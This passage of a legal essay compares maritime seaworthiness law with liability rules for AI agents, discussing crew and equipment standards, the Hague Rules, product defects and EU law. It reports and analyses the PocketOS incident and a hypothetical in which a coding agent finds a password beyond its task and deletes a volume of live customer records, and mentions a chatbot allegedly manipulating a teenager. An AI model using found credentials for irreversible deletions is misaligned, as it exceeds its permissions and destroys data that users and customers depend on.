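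The distinction can seem slight in practice. When the U.S. Supreme Court heard argument in *Usner v. Luckenbach Overseas Corporation* in 1970, the shipowner's lawyer, Charles Kohlmeyer, accepted that if a worker dropped grease on a deck and the next man slipped on it, that man could recover for unseaworthiness. Justice Thurgood Marshall said he could not see the difference between carelessly dropping grease and carelessly operating a winch. Kohlmeyer replied that the grease was a condition, even if it had been there for only a moment. Marshall later joined the majority.

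Douglas dissented, joined by Justices Hugo Black and William Brennan. He relied on *Crumady v. The J. H. Fisser* (1959), in which he had written the Court's opinion. The rigging in that case could take only three tons, but the winch's safety cut-off was set at twice that limit. Longshoremen overloaded the rigging and a rope broke. Douglas pointed out that the winch had no inherent defect and became dangerous because of how people used it. Harlan had often protested against the growth of strict liability at sea, but he dissented too, because he thought *Crumady* had already decided the question in Usner's favour.

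Demarest's answer to the dissenters is convincing. In *Crumady*, the cut-off was meant to protect people if somebody overloaded the rigging, but it was set wrong and could not. The ship was already unfit when the longshoremen made their mistake, whereas nothing was wrong on the Luckenbach until the operator moved the winch. Demarest argued that one careless act by a crew member should not count as unseaworthiness either, although the Court had noted that none of the ship's crew were involved in Usner's accident. He added that a continuous course of careless conduct could show that someone was unfit for the work.

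In the PocketOS case, the token left in a readable file resembled the grease, and the agent's command resembled the winch operator's slip. A court could call the exposed token a dangerous condition, by analogy with Usner's case, without deciding whether the agent was fit for its job. The comparison is imperfect because grease can hurt anyone who steps on it, while the token caused harm only through the agent's use of it.

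Usner lost on unseaworthiness, but federal law still entitled him to fixed weekly payments from his employer, the firm that loaded the ship. He sued the shipowner because a court could award far more. Kohlmeyer told the justices that in nearly all such cases the shipowner then tried to recover the money from the longshoreman's employer. Strict liability let the injured man sue the shipowner in those cases, but contracts and insurance often determined who finally paid.

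### What a broken part proves

*Unseaworthiness—Defined* (2025) is a model jury instruction from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States. It requires a shipowner to provide equipment reasonably suitable for its intended use and a reasonably competent and adequate crew, but not the best of either. The two standards are similar, but the court's comment adds that if gear fails "under proper and expected use", that alone proves the ship unseaworthy. The comment has no similar rule for a crew member who makes a mistake during ordinary work.

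This difference in proof makes sense for simple gear and for people. If a shackle breaks under a load it was supposed to hold, it was too weak for its job, whatever the reason. A winch operator who misjudges one movement in a day's work has shown only that he is fallible. As in the English cases, proving him unfit usually takes a pattern of mistakes or a single mistake that reveals basic ignorance.

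Not every hazard aboard a ship counts as a fault in its equipment. *Admiralty--Liability--Transitory Unseaworthiness* (DeLamielleure, 1963) discusses a case in which something noxious entered a ship from outside. The Supreme Court attributed the injuries to this "isolated and completely unforeseeable" event and held, with three justices dissenting, that the ship had no defect.

This difference in proof could decide a case about an AI agent. If PocketOS's agent were treated as equipment, its deletion of a database during a routine task might be enough to prove it unfit, whereas if it were treated as crew, someone would have to link the deletion to a lasting lack of knowledge, skill or disposition. The equipment analogy is weakest on what counts as proper use. A shackle has a rated load, but a coding agent accepts almost any instruction, and its maker could argue that giving it access to a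 powerful token was misuse.

### Care before the voyage

Cargo owners once had an absolute promise of seaworthiness too. Lord Blackburn said in 1877 that a shipowner promised a ship that was really fit, and that doing its best to make her fit was not enough. Shipping companies responded by adding ever more exclusions to their contracts, which most customers had to accept. The Hague Rules of 1924 were an international compromise, and more than 95 states have ratified them or their amended version, according to the UK Supreme Court's judgment in *Alize 1954 and another v Allianz Elementar Versicherungs AG and others* (2021), usually called the *CMA CGM Libra* after the ship.

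Under the Rules, a carrier, usually the shipowner or a company that has hired the ship, must exercise due diligence before the voyage and care properly for the cargo throughout. If cargo is damaged, its owner must first prove that the ship was unseaworthy at the start and that this caused the loss. The carrier must then pay unless it proves that it exercised due diligence. This helps the cargo owner, who may know little about how the carrier maintained the ship or chose the crew.

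If the ship was fit at the start, the carrier can rely on a list of exceptions. The nautical fault exception covers neglect by the master or crew in navigating or managing the ship. Another covers latent defects that due diligence would not have discovered. A more general exception applies if the carrier can prove that neither it nor anyone working for it was at fault. None of these exceptions covers a loss caused by a failure to exercise due diligence before departure.

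*Maxine Footwear* (1959) shows that a carrier's liability can depend on when the crew makes a mistake. While the ship was in port, her crew started a fire by thawing frozen pipes with an acetylene torch, and she eventually had to be scuttled. The carrier was liable for the cargo because the fire had made the ship unfit before she sailed. If the crew had made the same mistake at sea, the exceptions for fire and for management of the ship would probably have protected the carrier.

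Insurance was part of the bargain that excused carriers for their employees' carelessness. Sir Norman Hill, who represented British shipowners at the conference on the Rules, said cargo owners had come to agree that they could insure against negligent navigation more cheaply than carriers could. Carriers would otherwise have charged more for freight. A cargo owner who bears the loss under this exception will therefore often be insured against it.

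### The plan for leaving Xiamen

The CMA CGM Libra, a container ship, ran aground on 18 May 2011 as she left the Chinese port of Xiamen for Hong Kong. Her crew had received an official notice warning that many depths in the approaches were shallower than the chart showed. A careful navigator would have understood that the ship was safe only in the marked channel, which was deep enough. But the crew had not put the warning on the chart or in the passage plan, the written plan for the voyage. The master decided to leave the channel and pass on the wrong side of a buoy, and the ship struck an uncharted shoal.

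Salvage cost about $9.5 million. The owners claimed about $13 million in general average, the sharing of rescue costs also at issue in the Happy Aras case. Cargo owners with about 8% of the cargo refused to contribute, so the dispute was over roughly $800,000. The trial judge, Mr Justice Teare, found that the master was competent, and the cargo owners' expert did not criticise the company's safety system. Teare still held that the defective plan had made the ship unseaworthy. He thought the master would most probably have stayed in the channel if the warning had been on the chart.

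The owners argued that seaworthiness concerned the ship's own qualities and equipment, while planning a passage was part of navigation. They had supplied a competent crew, the latest chart and the notice. In their view, the crew's failure to use the chart and notice properly was a nautical fault, for which the owners were not responsible. They also said it would be wrong to expect an owner to second-guess the master's navigational decisions every time a ship left port.

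Lord Hamblen, writing for a unanimous court, agreed that planning a passage is part of navigation but said that it could still affect seaworthiness. A ship that left port with no plan, or with one bad enough to endanger her, would be unfit even if her crew had everything they needed to write a sound one. The defect did not have to be a quality of the ship herself. Courts had already found ships unseaworthy because of their documents, their systems and, in one case, an earlier call at a plague port, which meant that fumigation would ruin a cargo of lemons.

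A prudent owner would not delay a ship for every defect. Lord Hamblen gave the example of an open porthole. The ship is seaworthy if the crew can easily reach the porthole, because one would expect them to close it before any water comes in, but she may not be if cargo blocks the way. Nobody was likely to revisit the Libra's plan before she reached the danger, and the master could not see the shoal from the bridge. The Happy Aras hit a visible headland, which helps to explain why her poor plan did not by itself make her unseaworthy.

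The decision still leaves plenty of room for the nautical fault exception. If a competent master had ignored a good plan at sea, the carrier could probably have relied on the exception. The instructions and permissions that a deployer gives an AI agent beforehand resemble the passage plan. By analogy, the deployer could be responsible for a bad set-up even if the agent was capable. But a deployer can often watch, stop and reconfigure an agent while it works, so there is less reason to excuse the deployer for everything that goes wrong after the start.

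### A fitter's loose nuts

Carriers usually pay other firms to inspect and repair their ships. The House of Lords decided in *The Muncaster Castle* (1961) that hiring these firms does not transfer the carrier's duty of due diligence to them. According to the CML-CMI Database, the owners had sent the ship to reputable repairers for routine surveys and appointed a competent superintendent to supervise. A fitter employed by the repairers failed to tighten the nuts on some inspection covers. On a later voyage from Sydney to London, seawater came in through the covers and damaged the cargo.

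Nobody except the fitter had been careless. Tightening nuts was well within a skilled fitter's ability, so good practice did not require anyone to supervise him, and looking at the nuts or tapping them with a spanner would not have revealed the problem. Two lower courts ruled for the owners, and the Lords reversed them. They held that the work itself had to be done with due diligence, whoever did it, because otherwise an owner could avoid responsibility by hiring a good firm. Lord Radcliffe conceded that the wording of the Rules did not make the choice easy, since diligence "to make the ship seaworthy" might not mean quite the same as diligence to see that somebody else makes her so.

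The Lords treated shipbuilders differently. A carrier that buys or hires a ship is not responsible for careless work done before she came under its control, unless a skilled inspection would have revealed it. Otherwise, the carrier could be liable for the carelessness of every subcontractor who had supplied the builders. Lord Keith made an exception for a carrier that had helped design the ship or supervise her construction, which might be liable for defects it had caused or should have noticed.

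The owners could not escape liability by calling the loose nuts a latent defect, even though careful inspection after the repairs would not have revealed them. Lord Keith said that a defect is not latent if it results from careless work by the carrier's own repairers. The shackle in Sieracki's case is a better example of a latent defect, since its flaw was in the metal when the ship was built. The owner still had to pay because the shackle broke and injured a longshoreman. If it had damaged cargo instead, the carrier would probably have escaped liability for the goods under the Hague Rules.

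### The same failure under two laws

The two outcomes for the shackle reflect the different purposes of injury law and cargo law, not a disagreement between Britain and the United States. Since 1936 an American statute based on the Hague Rules has also required only due diligence towards cargo. American injury law protects people who work in dangerous conditions and may have little say over the state of the ship. The Hague Rules divide commercial risks between businesses that can insure and adjust their prices. It would be a mistake to mix the two rules, for example by citing Mitchell's case to make a carrier pay for every hidden defect that damages cargo, or the nautical fault exception to deny compensation to a sailor injured by a careless shipmate.

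The table applies both laws to five kinds of failure. The injured person is a seaman suing the shipowner that employs him, and the Hague Rules govern the cargo. The entries on sudden illness are the least certain. In the only similar English case, the master had hit his head, and the judge did not find the ship unseaworthy.

| Failure | Injury: what someone must prove | Injury: who bears the loss | Cargo: what someone must prove | Cargo: who bears the loss |
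|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incompetent crew | The seaman proves that a crew member fell short of ordinary seamen in skill or disposition, and that this caused the injury. | The shipowner, however carefully it hired. | The cargo owner proves that the crew was unfit at the start of the voyage and that this caused the loss. | The carrier, unless it proves due diligence. |
| Careless act by a competent crew member | The seaman proves negligence under the Jones Act. One careless act does not make the ship unseaworthy. | The shipowner, as employer. | For an act at sea, the carrier proves that it was part of navigating or managing the ship. For an act before departure, the cargo owner proves that it made the ship unseaworthy and caused the loss. | The cargo owner for an act at sea; the carrier if carelessness before departure made the ship unseaworthy. |
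| Sudden illness | The seaman proves that a shipmate's illness made the crew unfit. It is unclear whether sudden illness in a previously healthy person is enough. | The shipowner if the crew was unfit, even if nobody could have foreseen it. Otherwise the seaman, apart from maintenance and cure. | If the illness began at sea, the carrier proves that an exception applies, for example that nobody was at fault. If it began earlier, the cargo owner proves that it made the ship unseaworthy. | Probably the cargo owner if the illness began at sea. If it began earlier, the carrier, unless it proves due diligence. |
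| Discoverable defect | The seaman proves that the gear was unfit and caused the injury. Failure in proper use is enough to show unfitness. | The shipowner. | The cargo owner proves that the defect made the ship unseaworthy at the start and caused the loss. | The carrier, even if its contractor was the one who overlooked the defect. |
| Latent defect | The seaman proves the same as for a discoverable defect. | The shipowner, although no reasonable search would have found the defect. | The carrier proves that due diligence would not have revealed the defect. | The cargo owner. |

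## The case for judging agents as crew

Deployers mostly give agents work that people used to do, and they describe it much as they would to a person. A programmer who asks an agent to fix a failed login does not list every file and database it must leave alone, any more than a captain tells a new engineer not to flood the hold. Gabison and Xian call this task underspecification and point out that anticipating every situation would be prohibitively costly. Riedl and Desai note in *AI Agents and the Law* that computer science and law both recognise the problem.

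When nothing specifies exactly what a human worker should do, the law usually requires reasonable care, and a jury ordinarily decides what was reasonable, according to the legal site Lawfare. Supporters of the crew standard see no better test for agents. A coding agent told to tidy up a project has no specification comparable to a shackle's rated load. Anyone who calls its behaviour defective has to say what it should have done instead, and the obvious answer is whatever a good programmer would have done.

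The crew standard also allows for ordinary mistakes. Good programmers sometimes break working code, and Judge Hand's test required a seaman only to match the ordinary men in his calling. If every harmful mistake counted as proof of unfitness, no person or agent would be fit, and a deployer would learn nothing about which agents to trust.

*The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* (Rane, 2024) proposes that standard as a guide to how AI systems should behave in fields where human behaviour has set the norm. Legal scholars who want liability rules based on similar comparisons disagree about whose conduct a court should judge.

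### A crane without an operator

A crane operator might mistake the drop-off point and drop a steel frame on a passer-by. Another crane might tip over during normal use. A third, run by a computer with nobody in the cab, might drop a frame on someone because the computer made the same mistake as the operator. Abbott (2018), in *The Reasonable Computer*, says American law treats the computer-run crane like the one that tipped over, as a defective product whose manufacturer must pay however careful it was. He thinks the accident is more like the operator's, because the computer was doing a person's job and went wrong as a person might. He would therefore have a court ask whether a reasonable person would have dropped the frame there, and not how well the manufacturer designed the software.

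Manufacturers would benefit from this change, since a victim would have to prove that the computer acted unreasonably. Abbott would apply it only after a manufacturer proved that the computer was safer on average than a person. If a carmaker predicted one death every 200 million miles but its self-driving cars caused one every 50 million, strict liability would return.

Abbott accepts weaker protection for individual victims because he expects fewer of them. Suppose a human driver causes one death every 100 million miles and a computer causes one every billion. If each drives ten billion miles, they cause 110 deaths between them. Making the computer ten times safer reduces the total to 101, but replacing the human with an identical computer reduces it to 20. This reduction depends on the computer replacing a more dangerous driver. Yet Abbott would apply the same rule to a new taxi company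 that had never employed human drivers, though its cars might add journeys rather than replace those driven by humans. A similar doubt applies to agents that write software nobody would have paid a programmer to write.

Under Abbott's proposal, a company selling a coding agent would presumably have to show that the agent destroys less data than human programmers doing comparable work. Otherwise, the company would remain under strict liability.

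### An employer for software

*AI Entities as AI Agents* (Lior, 2020) treats AI systems as judgment-proof agents, meaning that they have no money to pay damages. It holds their principals, the people or firms that control them, responsible for the harm the systems do, just as vicarious liability holds employers responsible for their employees. Lior wants principals to be strictly liable because they can choose, train and monitor their agents and can buy insurance. Strict liability also gives principals a reason to consider how often they use an agent. Under negligence, a firm that takes reasonable care pays nothing for the accidents that still happen, however often it runs the agent.

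Lior's rule mainly determines who pays, and offers little guidance on what a competent person would have done. It also fits existing law poorly. Under the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American law from 2006, computer programs are instruments of their users and cannot be agents. Lior wants to amend it, and stresses that its comment describes programs "at present". Amending it would not remove the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's objection that nobody can be vicariously liable for something that cannot itself be liable. Lior replies that the principal is, technically, primarily liable. That avoids the objection, but it amounts to a new strict liability rule under the name of an existing doctrine.

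Courts would also have to identify the principal. In Lior's example of a security robot in a shopping mall, the mall is probably the principal if it sent the robot on patrol and could monitor it, but a designer who knew of a malfunction and failed to update the software would share the liability. In the PocketOS case, courts taking this approach would look first to PocketOS, and also to Cursor or Anthropic if either had known of a fault and not fixed it. Lee (2025), in *AI Agents' Shadow Principals*, thinks current agency law lacks adequate tools for AI agents, but would adapt it rather than abandon it.

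Employers are not usually liable for harm an employee causes while pursuing her own purposes instead of doing her job. Lior argued in 2020 that AI systems don't need this limit because they serve a single purpose and cannot pursue anything else. That is harder to believe now. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), imagines an agent that goes online to buy party supplies, gets into an unrelated exchange with a stranger and defrauds him. Ordinary employment rules would probably not make the agent's user liable for the fraud.

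### Misconduct as evidence against the developer

Ramakrishnan rejects vicarious liability as the main rule and argues that a court should instead ask whether the developer took reasonable care in making and releasing the model. The court should compare the model with a human wrongdoer only where that helps to answer this question.

American negligence law gives little protection against purely financial loss. If a careless developer releases an AI sales agent that defrauds a customer, the customer may have no negligence claim against the developer. Ramakrishnan compares the developer to a stock trader whose parrot escapes and says seemingly intelligent things about the market. Someone who loses money by following the parrot's advice cannot sue the trader, and existing rules give no reason to treat the developer differently. Ramakrishnan would therefore give developers a duty to take care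 not to release agents whose actions would be crimes or intentional wrongs, such as fraud, if a comparable human did them. In a partial precedent, New York's highest court allowed a claim against an investment bank over an employee's fraud because the bank knew or should have known of the risk. Ramakrishnan argues that a developer is even closer to the wrong because it made the agent rather than merely hiring it.

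Outsiders may also struggle to prove that a developer was careless. Ramakrishnan would let a jury infer carelessness from the model's behaviour alone if the model acted like a serious wrongdoer or clearly violated legitimate safety expectations. The jury could still side with the developer.

A duty modelled on fraud requires a way to tell when software has done wrong intentionally. Ayres and Balkin, in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, warn that current AI agents do not have intentions as humans do, so rules that depend on intention might leave harm without a remedy. Ramakrishnan thinks an agent that takes steps towards a goal has intentions in the relevant sense, whether or not it is conscious. Mr Justice Hewson reasoned similarly about a disabling lack of will in the Makedonia case.

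### Judging a destructive command

Suppose a coding agent working on a test system cannot log in to a service it needs. It finds a password elsewhere and uses it to delete a storage volume that it guesses belongs to the test system, much as an agent did at PocketOS. The volume turns out to hold customers' records.

An investigator using the crew standard first has to choose whom to compare the agent with, and the best choice is a competent software engineer with the same task, instructions and access. Comparing the agent with a specialist who knew the storage provider's system thoroughly would be too demanding. The deployer gave the agent an engineer's access, so comparing it with a student on a first placement would be too lenient.

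The investigator then asks what that engineer would have known. She would have known that her task concerned the test system, but she might not have known which volumes the live system used or everything the password allowed. She would have realised that she didn't know, though, and unlike the master of the Clan Gordon, she could have looked it up or asked. How much she should check depends on whether she can undo the command. It may be reasonable to restart a test program to see what happens, but not to delete storage for the same reason. Lack of time is also a weak excuse for an agent, since it reads documentation much faster than a person.

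The agent fell short on these facts, but small changes to them would alter the verdict. If the provider's website had wrongly labelled the volume as test data, a careful engineer could have made the same mistake. The agent would then have acted acceptably, although whoever wrote the label might be at fault. If the user had seen the volume's name and approved the deletion, the user would bear most of the blame.

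An employer would want to know why an engineer had done this before deciding how to respond. If she had not understood what the password could do, training might be enough. If she had understood the rules and ignored them, the employer might take away her access to live systems or dismiss her. Deployers have similar options with an agent. Adding a warning to its instructions may supply missing knowledge, but is less promising if the agent has already broken a clear rule. Deployers can also keep passwords out of its reach and require a person to approve deletions. They can replace the model too, though usually only the developer can retrain it.

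Dismissing a model differs from dismissing an engineer because other copies of the model keep working for other deployers, with the same weaknesses. But if the developer corrects the fault, it can update many copies at once, while no employer can retrain the whole engineering profession. A deployer that changed nothing after an agent's failure could face a claim for negligent supervision.

The legal rule determines who would pay for the lost records. Under Abbott's proposal, the supplier would pay, either because it could not prove its agent safer than human engineers or because a reasonable engineer would not have run the command. Lior would probably hold the deployer liable to its customers. Under Ramakrishnan's approach, customers suing the developer would have to overcome the rule limiting claims for purely financial loss. He cites *Robins Dry Dock & Repair Co. v. Flint*, in which a repair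 firm carelessly dropped a steamboat's propeller but was not liable to a third party that had a contract with the boat's owner. By analogy, customers whose records were in someone else's database might have no claim against the developer. The duty based on intentional wrongs would not help them much, because the agent guessed wrongly and did not intend to destroy their records. Ramakrishnan's alternative, a duty not to violate clear safety expectations, would help them more.

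### Which human?

An agent can find an obscure flaw in a program and then fail at something a trainee would get right. Abbott handles this unevenness by holding each act to the human standard. If diagnostic software outperforms physicians overall but is poor at detecting lung cancer, its supplier would probably be liable when it misses a tumour that a physician should have found. Courts are just as strict with people. In *Vaughan v. Menlove* (1837), an English court refused to apply a lower standard to a man of below-average intelligence. Oliver Wendell Holmes later wrote that the slips of someone born "hasty and awkward" trouble his neighbours as much as if they came from guilty neglect.

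Where agents outperform people, holding them to a human standard may be too lenient. An engineer might reasonably skip the appendix of a long manual, but an agent could read it in seconds. Once machines are safer than people and practical to use, Abbott would judge both by what a "reasonable computer" would have done, so a person could be liable despite doing her best.

Diamantis (2025), in *Reasonable AI*, objects that in many fields there are too few AI systems to provide a benchmark. Diamantis would instead combine people and AI systems doing the same kind of work, and call a system negligent if it causes injury more often than the whole group does. Suppose people carry out 900,000 deletions a year and destroy the wrong data 90 times, while agents carry out 100,000 and do so twice. The combined rate is 92 errors per million deletions, so an agent that makes 50 errors per million passes.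 The standard becomes stricter as better agents take over more of the work. If agents later carry out 900,000 of the million deletions, and people and agents each keep their old error rates, the combined rate falls to 28 per million and the same agent fails.

Ramakrishnan doubts that anyone can define the same kind of work for general-purpose models. If an assistant that runs an entire home malfunctions and the house burns down, there is no human job whose error rate can be compared with the assistant's. Comparing it with other AI systems raises further questions, such as whether to group them by model, by task or by the whole product built around the model. A human benchmark can also become circular. If nearly all doctors use the same diagnostic model, their error rate will largely be the model's own, so the model will hardly ever count as negligent.

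These objections are stronger against comparing error rates than against judging a single act. We can see that an engineer should identify a volume before deleting it without knowing the profession's error rate. Ramakrishnan accepts that a model's decision can sometimes be unreasonable because it weighs a risk badly, but finds negligence much harder to apply when a model produces an answer without any intelligible reasoning. The crew standard therefore works best for agents in recognisable jobs, whose steps another practitioner could follow and criticise, and offers little help with work that no person has done.

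### Agents cannot be punished

A sailor who wrecks a ship may lose his job, his certificate or his life. Kolt (2026) warns that incentives, monitoring and enforcement, the usual ways of controlling human agents, might not work on AI agents that make uninterpretable decisions at great speed and scale. Abbott agrees that liability would not influence a computer as it might a person, and sees no benefit in punishing a computer.

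Judging a crew member unfit is mainly a way to keep the ship safe. A prudent owner would replace a drunken engineer whether or not he deserved punishment. A deployer can restrict an agent for the same reason, and a court can order a person or company to pay damages. O'Keefe et al. (2025) propose imposing legal duties directly on AI agents, since leading systems can already read and reason about laws in ordinary language. Such duties could give developers a standard to build towards, even though an agent could not pay damages itself.

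Deployers should still consider the lack of sanctions when deciding how far to trust an agent. Justice Frankfurter expected people at sea to take precautions because their own lives depended on the ship. An employer who gives a new worker a key trusts her partly because she wants to keep her job and reputation. An agent has no livelihood to protect, so its deployer has more reason to limit what it can do.

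### Companies behind the agent

Describing an agent as a bad employee can draw attention away from the companies that built and deployed it, as the phrase "rogue customer AI" did after the PocketOS deletion. A Lawfare article criticizes popular approaches to AI safety for concentrating on the technology and overlooking the people who design, test and maintain it.

Ramakrishnan shows how a court could make the same mistake. A user asks whether a mushroom is edible, and the model wrongly says yes because its developer connected it to an unreliable database. If the model had good reason to trust the database, a court that judged only the model's conduct would find no fault, even if the developer chose the database carelessly.

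Such a rule could also encourage the wrong precautions. Suppose a developer can prevent people from misusing a dangerous ability either by training the model to refuse suspicious requests or by checking users' identities. If the developer is liable for the model's carelessness, it has some incentive to choose training, even if identity checks would prevent more harm.

Victims may also go uncompensated when everyone, including the agent, has been careful. Hawthorne asks in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk that agents will harm third parties. An agent that works as carefully as a good engineer will still sometimes destroy something valuable, and the victim would recover nothing under Abbott's negligence rule. Abbott concedes that his proposal would make it harder for consumers to get compensation, but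 thinks most would rather avoid the accident.

Legislatures can stop companies from using an agent's independence as an excuse. Ramakrishnan cites a California law that bars defendants from using an AI system's autonomy as a defence to civil liability. Under that law, evidence that an agent did what no competent engineer would have done may still help a victim.

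## The case for judging agents as equipment

Proving what a competent human would have done can be hard for an injured person. A patient may not even know that her hospital used an AI system to plan her treatment. If the system harms her and a court applies the crew standard, she has to find a comparable doctor, work out what that doctor would have known, and show where the system fell short. The company that made the system, by contrast, can rerun it on the same records and test whether changing it helps. Supporters of the equipment standard think the patient should only have to show how the product harmed her and that its maker could have made it safer.

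*Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) adds an economic argument. Leaving a loss with the victim can encourage people to avoid danger, but they can't avoid a system they don't know about. The developer and the hospital can both reduce the risk. Herbosch would ideally make developers pay for harm even if they were careful, except where a well-informed deployer chose to run the risk or where much of the system's benefit goes to the wider public.

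American product law grew out of similar imbalances, as Sharkey (2024) recounts in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*. In the early twentieth century, *MacPherson v. Buick* allowed people injured by a car to sue its manufacturer even if they had no contract with it. Factories later mass-produced goods by methods that Justice Roger Traynor of California called "beyond the ken of the general public", and courts began to hold manufacturers liable for defective goods even if they had taken all reasonable care. Sharkey sees AI as the next step in this history and would place liability on whoever could have prevented the harm most cheaply.

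Sharkey also expects lawsuits to reveal dangers. Drug companies test a medicine on a limited number of patients, and some risks appear only when many more people take it. The threat of a lawsuit gives the company a reason to keep looking. An agent will similarly encounter passwords, files and instructions that no tester thought of. Ramakrishnan fears the opposite effect, that developers will investigate and disclose less because their findings could be used against them. But drug companies must run trials before a regulator will approve a medicine, and Sharkey wants close monitoring of dangerous AI products before release as well as lawsuits afterwards. Ramakrishnan's worry is harder to dismiss if developers face no requirement for checks before release.

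### What counts as a defect

A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's design. Sharkey's example is a Coca-Cola bottle that explodes because of a hairline fracture in the glass. The maker is liable even if it took all possible care. A design defect is a flaw in the design itself, so every copy has it. A product has a warning defect if its maker left out reasonable instructions or warnings about a foreseeable risk and the product is not reasonably safe without them.

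American courts have two main tests for a defective design. Under the consumer-expectation test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary, reasonable consumer would expect. The risk-utility test weighs the dangers of a design against its benefits and the cost of making it safer. The 1998 Restatement on products liability, a summary of American law like the one on agency, contains a more demanding version of this test, in which the injured person must identify a reasonable alternative design that would have reduced the risk and show that the product was not reasonably safe without it.

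Sharkey reports that this alternative-design requirement has not caught on widely, although most courts use some form of risk-utility test. According to the casebook *Product Liability Law in the Age of AI*, most courts now weigh risk and utility when deciding what consumers are entitled to expect.

The burden of proof can matter as much as the test. Under a standard California jury instruction that Ramakrishnan quotes, the injured person must prove that the design was a substantial factor in causing her harm. The maker must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The Hague Rules similarly shift the burden to the carrier once a cargo owner has shown that an unfit ship caused the loss.

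### An agent that does not ask

Suppose a company sells thousands of firms the same coding agent, which can permanently delete stored data without asking anyone. While fixing a failed login for one firm, the agent erases a volume of live records.

Every customer has the same code, so a manufacturing defect like the cracked bottle is unlikely. One could still occur if engineers designed a confirmation step and a faulty release left it out. The company would then be liable for the resulting harm, however careful it had been, because the release departed from the design. Cursor's documentation described guardrails that failed to stop the PocketOS deletion. That failure would be a manufacturing defect if the guardrails broke, but not if they had never covered commands of that kind.

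If the company never planned a confirmation step, the claim would be for a design defect. The agent would probably fail the consumer-expectation test. A reasonable buyer knows that agents make mistakes but would hardly expect one to erase storage while fixing a login, especially if the company had advertised its safeguards.

Herbosch compares the risk-utility test to Judge Learned Hand's formula for negligence, under which people should take a precaution if it costs less than the harm it is expected to prevent. Suppose an agent carries out two million tasks a year and wrongly destroys live data once in every 100,000, at an average cost of $50,000. That makes 20 losses, or $1 million a year. If one task in 200 involves a permanent deletion, asking for approval each time means 10,000 prompts a year. If each prompt takes a dollar's worth of an engineer's time, the total is $10,000. Leaving aside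 the cost of building the feature, the prompts would pay for themselves by preventing a single loss.

Asking for approval of every command would be a much worse design. At 50 commands per task, it would produce 100 million prompts and cost $100 million, a hundred times the loss it was meant to prevent. People who constantly have to dismiss warnings also stop paying attention to them, which Herbosch calls alert fatigue. This may be what happened to the master of the Happy Aras and his watch alarm. The injured person therefore has a stronger case if she proposes confirmation only for irreversible commands. She could also point to Railway, which already delayed deletions made through its website by 48 hours. This might also support a claim against the storage provider for not applying the delay to deletions made by programs.

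The company might also have failed to warn buyers. If it had told them that the agent could use any password it found to delete data, a careful buyer might have moved the passwords. But the company generally has to warn the people who use or oversee the product, not everyone the product might harm. Herbosch notes that a maker of medical products may need to warn only the doctor. A stranger therefore benefits from a warning only if the buyer acts on it.

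Finally, the injured person has to show that the defect caused her loss. She would have to prove that the user would more likely than not have stopped the deletion if asked to confirm it, and he might have approved it anyway if he believed that the volume held test data. Ramakrishnan points out that courts often ease this kind of burden, for example by presuming that people would have followed a warning. A court could also presume that the user would have heeded a confirmation prompt, although the presumption would be weaker if the prompt did not make clear what the volume contained.

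### Bad data as a faulty material

Whether a design is legally defective depends largely on what was reasonable, so a person harmed by a careful developer's agent may receive no compensation. Herbosch suggests treating inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect, which would bring more failures under the stricter rule for manufacturing defects.

The argument depends on how we define the product. If the product includes the training process, the choice of data is part of the design. If it is only the finished model, meaning the numbers and operations that turn an input into an output, the training data resemble a material used in manufacturing, like the glass in a bottle. The developer would then be liable for harm caused by bad data, however carefully it had collected them. Herbosch acknowledges that no established case law takes this view, and thinks the right definition may depend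 on whether the developer or the deployer did most of the training.

The comparison works well for some mistakes. Suppose a developer buys a million recorded programming sessions to train a model, and the seller has marked thousands of them as successes even though they ended with somebody wiping a live database. The developer meant to use accurate records and got faulty ones, much as a bottler might get cracked glass. But if the records are accurate and too few of them show an engineer stopping to ask a question, the developer got exactly the data it chose, so it is harder to say that the model departs from its design.

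Herbosch would consider extending the category to inadequate training in general. Courts would then have to decide how much training is adequate, and Herbosch accepts that further training eventually costs more than it is worth. They would again be judging what was reasonable, which the rule was intended to make unnecessary. The proposal is more convincing if courts limit it to data that fail to meet the developer's own specification.

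### Software under European and American law

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), which replaces a 1985 directive, counts software, including AI systems, as a product and treats its developer as a manufacturer. According to the European Parliament's summary, *Liability for defective products*, the new rules cover products that first go on sale or into use after 9 December 2026. Member states have until the same date to adopt the rules into national law.

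Under the Directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts consider how the maker presented the product, how people could reasonably be expected to use it, whether it can keep learning, and how it might interact with other products. A developer could reasonably expect some customers to leave a password where a coding agent can read it, so PocketOS's set-up would be harder to dismiss as misuse.

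The injured person still has to prove the defect, the damage and the connection between them, but some rules make this easier. If she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, a court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence. If the maker doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. It also presumes a defect if the product did not meet mandatory safety rules designed to prevent the harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use. This last presumption resembles the maritime rule that gear which fails in proper use is unfit, except that the maker can rebut it. A court must also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely.

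The limits on compensation are more restrictive. Only natural persons can claim, and only for death, injury, damaged property, and destroyed or corrupted data. The law firm Cuatrecasas notes in its *New directive on liability for defective products* (2024) that the rules cover property with both private and professional uses. They exclude property used only for work, data used for professional purposes, and purely financial loss. A person whose agent erased her family photographs could therefore claim compensation, but a European company in PocketOS's position could not, even if the agent was plainly defective.

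American law is less settled. The best-known ruling, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, concerns a chatbot. Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide, alleging that the Character.AI app had manipulated him with disturbingly realistic conversations. In May 2025, Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, allowed the product claims to proceed. In her order, quoted in Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, she treated the app as a product where the claims concerned defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". The companies had argued that the chatbot's output was protected speech. Conway replied that they had not explained why words strung together by a language model are speech, as Brittain (2025) reported in *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother's Lawsuit Over Suicide*.

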